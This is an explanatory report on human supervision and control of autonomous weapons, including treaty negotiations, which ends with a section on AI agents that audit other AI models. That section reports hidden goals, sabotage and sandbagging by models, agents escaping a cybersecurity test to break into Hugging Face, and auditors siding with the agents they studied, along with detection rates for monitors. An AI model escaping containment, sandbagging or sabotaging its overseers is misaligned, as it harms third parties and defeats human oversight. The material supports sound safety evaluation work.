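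A randomised trial with doctors shows that automation bias can be strong even without boredom or danger. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half received sound advice throughout, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 73%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

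The trial was small. Because every doctor received AI advice, it measures the harm done by bad advice, not whether AI helps doctors overall. But the doctors had about 12 minutes per case and knew that AI makes mistakes, while an air-defence crew may have only seconds.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot is an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode.

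The engineers had adapted this mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among all kinds of aircraft, where mistakes in identification are much more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army became confident in the mode after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

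Two of Patriot's 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to base when a battery in Kuwait classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired in self-defence. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, they were acting on the computer's recommendation. The Cove, an Australian Army website, attributes the accident to several failures that compounded one another. A British inquiry thought that the aircraft's identification transponder had probably failed and that Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. If so, even a sceptical crew would have had little information to contradict the computer.

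Commanders responded by telling batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before Patriot fired. The rest of the system stayed in automatic mode. In early April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But in automatic mode a launcher fires as soon as it is ready and has a target, so the first available one fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

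The second look was supposed to make an accidental launch less likely, but the officer who ended the standby did not know, or had forgotten, what the system would do next, and so could not use his control over it properly. An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair and a product of hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

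Hawley's criticism of the Army is persuasive, partly because it predates the accidents. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence, and a senior specialist on the investigation later said that it predicted everything that happened. The Army nevertheless reduced its crews' experience and training after the Gulf War. The board also criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

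Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, offered another explanation in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. He asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, since the coalition controlled the skies and almost any aircraft over Iraq was American or British. If they could not tell an aircraft from a missile, they needed much tighter rules. But a ban on attacking aircraft would not have been enough, because the system had classified both aircraft as missiles. The rule would have had to require confirmation from another source.

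The Air Force imposed such a rule after the second accident. Patriot units could no longer fire, even in self-defence, without specific permission from the Air Force authority that controlled them. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so in Hawley's view the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came within Patriot's reach, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested.

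### Two airliners

On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Boulanin and colleagues treat this as a case of under-trust, because the crew took the aircraft for a descending fighter and disregarded the correct altitude readings from the ship's Aegis combat system. Puscas instead blames an overly complex display and the crew's over-trust in Aegis, which led them not to challenge its identification of the aircraft. The Pentagon's inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew, under stress, had fitted the data to the attack they expected.

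These interpretations conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns the correct altitude, which the crew ignored, and the other concerns the wrong identification, which they accepted. Over-trust in Aegis is the weaker explanation, since the inquiry traced the identification largely to an operator who had wrongly attributed a military transponder signal to the airliner. An order to trust the system more might have helped with the altitude, but it would not have corrected that operator's mistake. The crew needed to know which information was reliable, and a display that made a change in altitude obvious would probably have helped more than any general attitude to the system.

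Air France Flight 447 is the standard example of a crew that could not take over effectively when the automation stopped. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot when ice blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic about four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

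French investigators concluded that the crew never recognised the stall. The pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the measured speed became very low and started again when a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response. Boulanin and colleagues attribute the accident to the sudden transfer of control from autopilot to pilot. The transfer was important, but the warning might have confused even a crew that had been flying by hand throughout the flight. The pilots had working controls and several minutes to respond, far longer than many weapon operators get, but they did not understand their situation.

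Accidents show how supervision can fail, but not how often it does, because when an operator notices a false track and cancels a launch, there is usually no inquiry or newspaper report. The Patriot, Iran Air and Air France cases show that a trained person with a working switch is not enough to guarantee safety, but they cannot show that supervisors are useless.

### How many supervisors?

One response is to add more people. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who study rescue robots, proposed a formula for the number a team needs, which Boulanin and colleagues recommend as a guide for autonomous weapons:

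Nh = Nv + Np + 1

In the formula Nh = Nv + Np + 1, Nh is the number of humans, Nv the number of vehicles and Np the number of payloads they carry, such as cameras or weapons. The extra person is a safety officer. Four vehicles with one payload each need 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 people, and each further vehicle with one payload adds two more.

Murphy and Burke derived the rule from teams that used robots to search collapsed buildings. They considered what each team member had to watch and which of these jobs one person could safely do together. These robots mainly let people see into places they cannot enter, so somebody has to look through the camera however well the robot drives itself. Murphy, in *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, reports that in experiments two responders sharing one robot were nine times better at finding a victim than one responder alone.

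This is good evidence for a second person in a search, but not for the same ratio in other tasks. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one person supervised 100 ground and aerial robots in urban settings. Murphy and Burke's rule would require 101 people even if none of the robots carried a payload. NASA research suggests a much lower limit for aircraft. Aerospace America reports that operators could concentrate on only one problem at a time, and that more than four aircraft would be too many. Researchers on a related NASA project told Urban Air Mobility News that the right ratio depends on more than the number of aircraft.

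These findings are compatible if they concern people doing different jobs. Someone who gives a swarm general goals does less for each robot than someone who searches rubble through a robot's camera or has to rescue an aircraft in trouble. The staffing rule is based on the number of machines, but the number of people needed depends on how much attention the machines require and when. If 100 drones each raise one query an hour and a person needs two minutes per query, that makes 200 minutes of work per hour, which requires at least four people. Four would be too few if the queries came all at once, as they might if an enemy jammed the drones' navigation.

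The rule is not worth using for software, because a program may run as one copy or a thousand without changing what people have to check, and it has no obvious equivalent of a payload. The method behind the rule is more useful. Murphy and Burke listed what people must watch, then asked which of these jobs one person can do at the same time.

### What can make supervision better

The most promising remedy is to give supervisors something worthwhile to do. People stay more alert when they search for a defined object or look for anomalies than when they only wait for an alarm. Designers can also send messages that prompt the operator to check the system, but pointless checks will soon become routine. Mica Endsley, an expert on situational awareness whom Puscas interviewed, says that operators need meaningful tasks.

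Boulanin and colleagues go further and suggest that it may be better to keep people in direct remote control of targeting. A drone could fly and search by itself while a person selected each target, so it would no longer be an autonomous weapon. This would avoid much of the problem, but it requires a link the enemy cannot jam and enough time to decide on each target, and a ship facing a dozen missiles has neither. Hawley thinks defence against a large missile attack clearly requires a high level of automation, because operators who distrust the system and stay too closely involved could be overwhelmed.

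Better interfaces can help people use the attention they have. Puscas describes studies of reconnaissance drones in which operators wanted to "fly the camera". They cared about what they could see, not about the aircraft's roll and pitch, so designers left the flying to software and gave them controls for the view. An interface can also show how accurate its information is likely to be, which might help operators decide when to doubt it. In the F-18 accident, a clear warning that the launchers would fire as soon as they were ready might have prevented the order.

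The American directive on autonomous weapons requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. Puscas cautions against taking this as a demand for simplicity, because a simple screen can hide a system's complexity without reducing it. A dashboard that explains why software has classified an object as a tank gives the operator a reason to agree or disagree, but also more to read in the same few seconds. Puscas concludes that such displays are valuable but can also weaken human control.

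Training has to cover the weapon's weaknesses as well as its normal operation. Hawley wants crews to practise on difficult cases until they learn when to trust the machine and when to check it. Simulators can provide some of this practice, but instructors find it hard to recreate extreme situations, where the supervisor matters most. Skills also fade without practice, and a weapon that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did during training.

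After 2003, the Army taught crews to question Patriot's classifications and added incidents like the two shoot-downs to their training. But by 2017 the courses were not much longer, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Flawed advice also misled the doctors in the 2025 trial, even though they had received training.

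Several supervisors can share the work if each has a distinct task. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that one person could watch the targets, another the surroundings and another the system itself. They also want procedures that prevent any one operator from deciding alone. These measures reduce each person's workload and let colleagues correct one another, but only if the supervisors share information. The F-18 accident involved people at both battalion and battery level, and the order was dangerous because its sender did not consider the batteries' operating mode.

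Murphy gives a less serious example from the response to Hurricane Michael in 2018. Two drone teams were mapping neighbouring areas when one included part of the other's area in its flight plan. Both drones were soon in the overlap at the same altitude. One team noticed and moved its drone away, but it is unclear whether the other, less experienced team ever noticed. Having a second team prevented a collision, though dividing the work between two teams had also helped create the danger.

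### When supervision is necessary

Boulanin and colleagues conclude that in most situations a human supervisor cannot be the only safeguard. They still consider supervision necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings, because circumstances may change after activation in ways that nobody foresaw when setting the limits. They would expect every weapon that targets people to have a supervisor or be under direct human control. They would exempt only weapons that attack nothing but objects, in narrow circumstances where the limits on the weapon and its surroundings already protect civilians well enough. The ICRC likewise calls supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off, an absolute minimum, but warns that it does not solve every problem.

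Even an unreliable supervisor is useful if the other limits are tight. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a weapon that searched a large area all day had 4.8 expected wrongful triggers, and one confined to a small area for two hours had 0.04. If a supervisor prevented half of them, the first weapon would still make an average of 2.4 wrongful strikes per operation, while the second would make about one every 50 operations.

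Even "half" may be optimistic, because the supervisor often sees the scene through the weapon's own sensors. Fog that causes the software to classify a tractor as a tank may also mislead the person watching the video. A planner therefore has little justification for letting a weapon cover a larger area or run longer just because someone will be watching it.

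## Combining the measures, in a single operation and in draft treaty rules

A supervisor cannot make up for a large area or a long running time, so a planner has to choose the limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision together. A 2019 workshop held by Boulanin and colleagues offers a model for this choice. Participants worked through fictional but realistic attacks on land, in the air, at sea and under water. They varied the target profile, the sensors, the communication links and the people who might be nearby, and no single combination of measures suited every case. Governments drafting a treaty have a harder problem, because they have to set limits for operations that nobody has planned yet.

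### How the model works

The planner looks first at the weapon: what it attacks, how wide its effects are, whether it moves, what its sensors can detect, how complex it is and how long it runs by itself. The planner then considers how well users can predict, watch and control the setting, and how far an enemy can interfere. Finally, the planner asks whether the people can do their part, since they may be too slow for the situation or may not understand the weapon well enough. Dividing the work among several people can strengthen control, but can also weaken it if each person assumes that someone else is checking.

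If one type of control measure is weak or impractical, the others have to be stricter. For example, more supervision would not help much if the supervisor saw only the weapon's own blurry camera image, so the planner would have to shrink the area, shorten the running time or keep civilian vehicles out.

The right mix of measures can change during an operation. A drone on its way to a search area may need little supervision, but it needs much more once it is armed and looking for targets.

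### Three operations

The table describes three weapons with invented but realistic details.

| | Missile defence on a ship at sea | Loitering munition over a town | Sentry gun at a border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Incoming missiles | Air-defence vehicles | People |
| Reach | The air close to the ship | Several square kilometres | A few hundred metres |
| Civilians | Almost none | Many, mostly out of sight | Few, but they may try to cross |
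| Time for a person to judge a target | Seconds | Minutes, if the link works | From 40 seconds to a few minutes |

On the ship, control depends mostly on the limits on the weapon and the emptiness of the surroundings. A missile that appears over the horizon 20 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres per second arrives in 67 seconds. If twelve arrive together, an operator who judged them one by one would have less than six seconds for each. Boulanin and colleagues use this situation as their example of when stricter limits on the weapon and its environment have to compensate for the supervisor's limitations. The gun's narrow target profile and the captain's decision about when to use the automatic mode therefore matter more than any check on single targets.

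This combination stops working if the ship enters a strait under an air route. Speed is no longer a reliable way to recognise a missile, because an airliner cruises at about 250 metres per second. The captain could restrict the gun to objects approaching just above the waves, which would exclude airliners at cruising height but also missiles that dive from above. The captain could also leave the automatic mode off until an attack has clearly begun. Both options make the ship less safe, but a planner cannot make up for the weaker protection the environment provides without accepting some loss of safety.

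No combination of measures seems good enough for use over the town. Israel's Harpy NG loitering munition can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours. If an army limited a similar weapon to ten minutes, one district and one strike, and to vehicles transmitting on a military radar frequency, it would be unlikely to hit a civilian car. But the enemy may have parked the radar vehicle against a block of flats, and whether the harm to residents would be excessive depends on who is inside. The army cannot determine that through the weapon's settings, and it cannot clear the town of civilians.

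Control therefore depends almost entirely on the supervisor, who has to act through a link that the enemy has every reason to jam. A fail-safe rule could make the munition abandon its attack whenever the link fails. But then it could attack only when a person was able to select the target anyway, so the army would gain little by letting the software select it. The better choice is to have a person select the target, or to use another weapon.

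The British Royal Air Force reached a similar conclusion about its Brimstone missile, which originally searched by itself for vehicles inside a box its user had drawn on a map. This mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the air force issued an urgent requirement for a version with laser guidance, which lets a person select the target.

At the border, the human decision to fire is the most important measure. The gun is fixed and a fence marks its area, so its user knows where any shot will land, but not whether the person crossing the strip is an enemy soldier, a deserter who wants to surrender, or a refugee. This uncertainty is why Boulanin and colleagues expect supervision or direct human control for every weapon aimed at people.

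The guard usually has time to decide. Someone running across 200 metres of open ground at five metres per second takes 40 seconds, and someone walking takes more than two minutes. A loudspeaker warning can keep people out and let the guard see how they react. The weak point is that the guard may stop paying attention after a month of alarms set off by deer. An army may then be tempted to remove the guard from the decision, and the equipment may already allow this. South Korea's Super aEgis II sentry gun, for example, reportedly has a fully autonomous mode.

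### Which measures can replace others

The earlier calculation of wrongful triggers can include a supervisor who stops some of them:

Expected wrongful strikes = d × A × T × q × (1 − s)

As before, d is the density of non-targets, A is the area, T is the running time and q is the chance of mistaking a non-target for a target. The new term, s, is the share of wrongful triggers that the supervisor stops in time. If s is 0.8, removing the supervisor makes wrongful strikes five times as frequent. The planner could offset this by cutting the running time to a fifth, for instance from 50 minutes to 10.

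The arithmetic makes replacement look easier than it is, because it covers only certainty about the effects. Boulanin and colleagues also require users to exercise judgement and intent in each attack, and a shorter timer does not show that anyone has done so. They do allow some weapons that attack only objects to run without supervision in narrow circumstances, and a gun that defends an unstaffed desert radar against missiles might qualify. (Their report states at one point that users need all three types of measure in all foreseeable scenarios, and at another in most of them. Only "most" fits with this exception.)

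Boulanin and colleagues do not allow the same flexibility between stages of a weapon's life. They hold that human involvement at earlier stages "cannot be a substitute" for control measures at the point of use. In 2018 the UN's expert group listed the phases at which people could exercise control, from the first study of a weapon through its design, purchase and deployment to its use and a later assessment. Delegates, by contrast, tended to treat these phases as equally important.

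This is the most important restriction in the model, and it seems right, because an engineer cannot know which vehicles will be on a particular road three years later. Designers cannot exercise control during use for the commander, though they can make it impossible, for instance by leaving out a timer. Before buying a weapon, an army can at least test whether the planned supervision works by running trials with the soldiers who will operate it.

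Planners also have to check whether several measures could fail for the same reason. A single jammer may cut the supervisor's link, stop the user from watching the surroundings, and make the weapon misjudge its position and leave its permitted area. An onboard timer and a cap on the number of strikes would still work, so a planner who expects jamming should rely more on those.

### The missing thresholds

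The model shows a planner which measures to strengthen, but not how much is enough. Two officers could apply it correctly to the same town, and one could approve a ten-minute search while the other refused any autonomous attack. The model also never definitively rules out using a weapon, so a commander who wants to use one can always argue that some other measure makes up for the weak one.

Boulanin and colleagues left out thresholds partly on purpose. They think that specifying the criteria for human control in technical detail may be difficult and perhaps counterproductive. They would prefer rules about particular types of weapon, the circumstances of their use and the supervision they need. Such rules can be definite without containing a number. For example, a rule can forbid a certain kind of weapon in a certain kind of place.

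Daniele Amoroso, a legal scholar, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, have proposed such rules. Each one has the form "if the weapon, its mission and its setting have these properties, then people must have at least this much control". The "if" part covers three things:

- What the weapon is for: whether it defends or attacks, whether its users knew of the target in advance, and whether the target is a person, an object with people inside or an empty object.
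- Where it operates: how changeable the place is, and whether civilians, friendly troops or hostile autonomous machines may be present.
- How it works: in particular whether it learns, belongs to a swarm or loiters.

The "then" part uses five levels of control. The first four match the scale that SIPRI and the ICRC use: a person selects the target (level 1), chooses from the software's list (level 2), approves the software's choice (level 3) or can only veto it (level 4). At level 5, nobody is involved after activation.

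Levels 1 and 2 are the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions, but only if people could still prevent disastrous errors, answer for crimes and make the moral decisions about life and property. A purely defensive weapon that attacks only objects might operate at level 4 in a predictable setting. Level 3 might be acceptable against targets that the weapon's users identified in advance, or against people in places such as deserts and the high seas when no civilians are there. If a weapon can learn, swarm or loiter, that is a reason to keep it at level 1 or 2. Level 5 is ruled out unless the weapon's area and time of operation are so limited that a human still in effect chooses the target. A salvo of missiles fired at a particular line of tanks would meet this condition, and would even count as level 1, because the person who fired it chose the tanks.

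The three operations are easier to judge under these rules. The ship's gun could operate under a supervisor with a veto. A person would have to choose the target for the munition loitering over the town, because civilians are present. The sentry gun could at most propose a target for a person to approve, and only if the strip really had no civilians in it.

Under the proposal, somebody still has to judge whether a place is "sufficiently structured" for an exception, but doubt leads to more human control. A commander who is unsure how predictable a valley is can argue either way under the SIPRI and ICRC model, but under these rules has to fall back on level 1 or 2. The default would also matter in talks that require consensus, where a state can currently block a restriction but, once the default was agreed, could block only an exception. However, states would first have to agree on the default,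 and those that want more freedom have little reason to do so.

Level 2 is the weakest part of the scheme, because a person can satisfy it by always picking the top entry on the list. Amoroso and Tamburrini see a related danger at the lower levels and ask for training and for displays that explain why the machine proposes a target. Those requirements should apply at least as strictly at level 2, because the default depends on that level.

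### The ICRC's proposed treaty

The ICRC has called since 2021 for binding rules that would apply in addition to existing law. It wants two prohibitions:

- Unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain.
- Autonomous weapons that their makers designed, or their users employ, to target people directly.

All other autonomous weapons would have to stay within these limits:

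- They may attack only objects that are military by nature.
- Users must limit how long and over what area the weapons operate.
- Users must limit the scale of use, including the number of strikes.
- Users may employ them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- As far as feasible, a person must be able to supervise them effectively, intervene in time and switch them off. If this is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

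The list contains all three types of control measure, but unlike the SIPRI and ICRC model, it does not let a planner make up for a weaker measure with a stronger one. The treaty would forbid an attack in a town even if the weapon ran only for a short time, and an attack on a bridge even if the supervisor was attentive. Supervision is the only item for which the list provides a substitute. This fits the evidence that people supervise machines badly, although a weapon that can destroy itself after an hour may still do harm during that hour.

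The ship's gun could meet all these limits at sea, but the munition over the town could not, no matter how briefly it searched. The treaty would ban the sentry gun if it selected and shot people by itself. If a guard really decided on each shot, the gun would not be an autonomous weapon, so the ICRC and the two scholars disagree less about this case than their wording suggests.

The treaty would still let users set the numerical limits. It requires a limit on duration, but a state could set that limit at 30 days and claim to comply. The rule about civilians is much harder to evade because it depends on whether civilians are in fact present, though states would argue about how sure a commander must be that there are none.

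The ICRC argues that states should act early, because the most successful weapons bans came before anyone had used the weapons in battle. Its examples are certain exploding bullets, which states renounced in 1868, and blinding lasers. The comparison supports a ban on future weapons that target people more than it supports the other limits, since armed forces have used guided mines and missile defences for decades. For those limits, it is more relevant that bans on weapons aimed at people have not stopped armies from developing similar weapons against objects, and a state could keep its naval guns after joining such a treaty.

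Some states prefer national weapon reviews, in which a government's lawyers check a new weapon against existing law. The ICRC supports these reviews but considers them insufficient because states disagree about which limits the law already contains, so two competent reviews of the same munition could reach opposite conclusions. A government can also change its own policy later, and a treaty would give other states grounds to object if it did.

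### The experts' text

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts has been more cautious. In 2023 it agreed that states should, "when necessary", limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation, and should train its operators. These measures are nearly the same as those on the ICRC's list, but "when necessary" lets each state decide when the limits are needed. The group listed as prohibited only weapons that existing law already forbids, and it did not restrict other weapons to places without civilians.

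The group's next mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding declaration, so delegations that disagreed about which it should be could still work on the same draft. From 2024 the Dutch chair revised this draft from session to session as a "rolling text". The May 2025 version called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which included both "judgement", the term the Americans preferred, and the more common "control". The phrase is as vague as "appropriate" in the Pentagon's directive.

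Support for the text grew quickly. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project linked to the campaign Stop Killer Robots, counted 46 states that by the end of 2025 were willing to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Another 26 joined them in March 2026, and four more at the group's last session, which began on 31 August. Of these 76 states, 70 belonged to the CCW, a majority of its members. On 25 August, the UN secretary-general and the ICRC had jointly called the group's work "an ideal basis" for negotiations.

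The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reported that the session ended with 128 countries in consensus on a document that could lead to global rules. This figure overstates the enthusiasm, because it is the treaty's entire membership and consensus means only that nobody objected. By the morning of the final day, 53 states had spoken for themselves in the formal meetings, according to Automated Decision Research. The 76 supporters had endorsed versions from before that week's bargaining, so their support does not automatically extend to every change in the final wording.

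### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group's mandate expired in 2026, and the CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do next. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ran past its planned end into the early hours of Saturday, 21 November. Halfway through, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

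They did not get a mandate to negotiate one. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the outcome as a pledge, weakened by Russia's opposition, to hold further talks to develop new rules within two years. The agreement left open whether those rules would be legally binding. A diplomat from a country that wants new laws called it "disappointing but could have been much worse".

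Other accounts of the same decision differ widely. ABC News reported that the effort to set rules had stalled. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement from the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference. The ministry welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument and called it a significant step forward. These accounts are compatible because diplomats may now draft rules, which the earlier mandate allowed only in the form of elements, but have not agreed to make them binding. In 2023, the ICRC and the UN secretary-general asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026, and states have missed that date.

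The main positions are as follows.

- The states seeking a treaty, nearly 100 at the conference, want binding prohibitions and restrictions. Brazil has presented joint statements for a group that grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to 47 a year later, and the African members of the CCW also support a binding instrument.
- The United States opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It has long preferred non-binding principles and good practices, together with national reviews of weapons.
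- Russia also opposed such a mandate. It maintains that existing humanitarian law is sufficient.
- China has said that it could accept a binding agreement when conditions are ripe, but for a very narrow class of weapons. In 2022 it proposed to ban those that are lethal, act without human intervention throughout their task, cannot be stopped, strike indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

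China's position is further from that of the treaty's supporters than it sounds. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop, so a ban limited to weapons with all five features would affect almost nothing that armies use or are likely to buy. It would not restrict the munition over the town if someone could switch it off.

Israel sided with the United States and Russia, according to The News International. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) observes that the reluctant countries are those that have the technology. Their reluctance matters more than the number of supporters, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. The ICRC describes the same difficulty with mines, where military powers hesitate to give up a weapon before their potential adversaries do.

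The supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, as other states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, so that no single government could block the text. They could adopt something close to the ICRC's list, including its rule about places without civilians, but the United States and Russia would probably not take part. If the supporters stay in the CCW, they keep those two states in the negotiations until 2028, but will probably have to accept more phrases like "when necessary", under which each army decides for itself how strict its limits should be.

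## What carries over from weapons to AI evaluation agents

States have not agreed on limits for AI agents that test other AI models, but AI companies, a government institute and independent evaluators already use such agents. Their experience helps show which limits on weapons could also work for evaluation agents, and where the comparison fails.

### What evaluation agents do now

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes three agents that test other AI models. The first looks for a hidden goal in a model trained to keep it secret. It can chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. It found the goal in only 13% of attempts, partly because it fixated on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The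 second agent writes tests for a behaviour that researchers specify, such as flattery. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The third holds hundreds of conversations with a model in search of anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

Anthropic has audited every new Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model simulates situations and another scores the tested model's behavior. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the company's method, each model goes through 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, so that others would regard its results as neutral.

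The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built its own tests on Petri. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation agent that simulates everything the tested model interacts with, including its users and the output of its tools. The tested model acts as a research assistant at an AI company, and the institute looks for signs that the model sabotages safety research. If the model refuses a task or says that this must be a test, the agent can rewind the conversation and try something else.

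One evaluation found no sabotage in four models. An AI grader had flagged some transcripts, but people reviewed a sample of them and found that every flag in it was mistaken. The evaluation agent also made mistakes. Instructed to look for misbehaviour, it turned a harmless task about improving a model's mathematics into one about solving pupils' homework for them, which the tested models sometimes refused to do. Anyone who saw only the number of refusals would have blamed the tested models for a problem the agent had created.

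METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has used agents to investigate a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, as much text as 10,000 novels, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the investigating agents sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One suggested that a criticism of an attacker might be overstated, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which referred to the unauthorised message board where the attackers were coordinating.

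METR warned that its agents might have made errors nobody caught, and that its method would not have held up if the agents had been deceptive. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, quote these warnings and measure how well current models judge transcripts that people had already labelled. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of "sandbagging", in which a model hides what it can do.

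Violations may be rare, in which case most flags would be wrong even at those rates. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. The AI reader would flag eight of them, along with about 50 that contain none, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. People would have about 58 transcripts to read instead of 1,000, but they would miss the two cases among the rest. Hall and Thompson conclude that these readers are useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but unsuitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case. An inspectorate looking for a single forbidden capability would need to catch nearly every case.

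The broadest measurement of open-ended auditing is *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, in each of 56 models. An agent questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied prompts.

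People and agents may do better together. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the company had trained to sabotage it, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, the sample is tiny, and the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

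These results support using agents to find leads for people to check. They give much less reason to trust an agent that reports finding nothing.

### The limits, translated

Boulanin and colleagues recommend their three types of control measure partly because the measures are not tied to a specific technology and so would also suit future weapons. The counterparts in this table are inferred from their scheme; Boulanin and colleagues did not propose them.

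| Measure for a weapon | Counterpart for an evaluation agent | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Which models it may test, and with what kinds of test | The inspector can name the exact model instead of a general pattern |
| Area | Which machines, networks and accounts it may use | Distance hardly matters, and one forgotten password can open up a new area |
| Duration | Running time and a budget for computing | A thousand copies can do months of work in an hour, so a clock is not enough |
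| Number and size of strikes | What it may change and what it may send out | Staff can restore a deleted file but cannot recall a leaked one |
| Shutdown rules | When it must halt, and how it preserves the record | Halting is usually safe, but an unfinished test can look like a clean result |
| Control over the environment | A copy of the model on isolated computers | Staff can build the setting for the purpose |
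| Supervision | A person who can watch the agent and halt it | The agent can usually wait for an answer, as a missile defence cannot |

Researchers already use several of these limits. *AcademiClaw* (2026), a set of tasks for testing AI agents, limits each run to 60 minutes, after which the software stops the agent and scores whatever it has finished. Sheshadri and colleagues set a similar limit of 25,000 tokens. These limits were presumably meant to keep runs comparable and affordable, and nobody had to protect an unwilling company's secrets. The examples show that such limits are easy to enforce, but not that they are enough for an inspection.

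The largest difference is in the target row. The inspector already knows which model the agent will test, so rules about the target are less useful to an inspectorate than to a commander. The inspectorate has to rely more on rules about machines, accounts and outgoing data.

### What makes an agent easier to control than a weapon

An inspectorate and an inspected party can build the environment in which an evaluation agent works, whereas a commander has to find a place without civilians or keep them out of it. They can put a copy of the model being evaluated on computers without an outside connection and give the agent nothing else to work on. If the agent corrupts the copy, staff can load another. Unlike the fence around a minefield, this isolation has to last only for the evaluation run.

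The inspectorate can also repeat the test. A commander cannot repeat a battle, but Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times against every model with each set of tools. Human inspectors cannot do this, because after the first attempt they know the answer. Repetition helps most with findings that an agent makes only occasionally. When it could only chat with the model, the agent recognised excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 runs. If runs are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one of five would recognise it. Someone would still have to tell the right guess from the wrong ones, and repetition does not help if every copy of the agent misses the same behaviour.

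Finally, software can record everything the agent does. *AcademiClaw* keeps the full transcript of each run, including every command, and a snapshot of the agent's workspace before and after. A mine keeps no record of which ships it ignored, or why. An inspector can use the agent's record to examine questionable steps after the run. Such a review is of little use after a missile launch, but it is often soon enough when the step was a question to a model.

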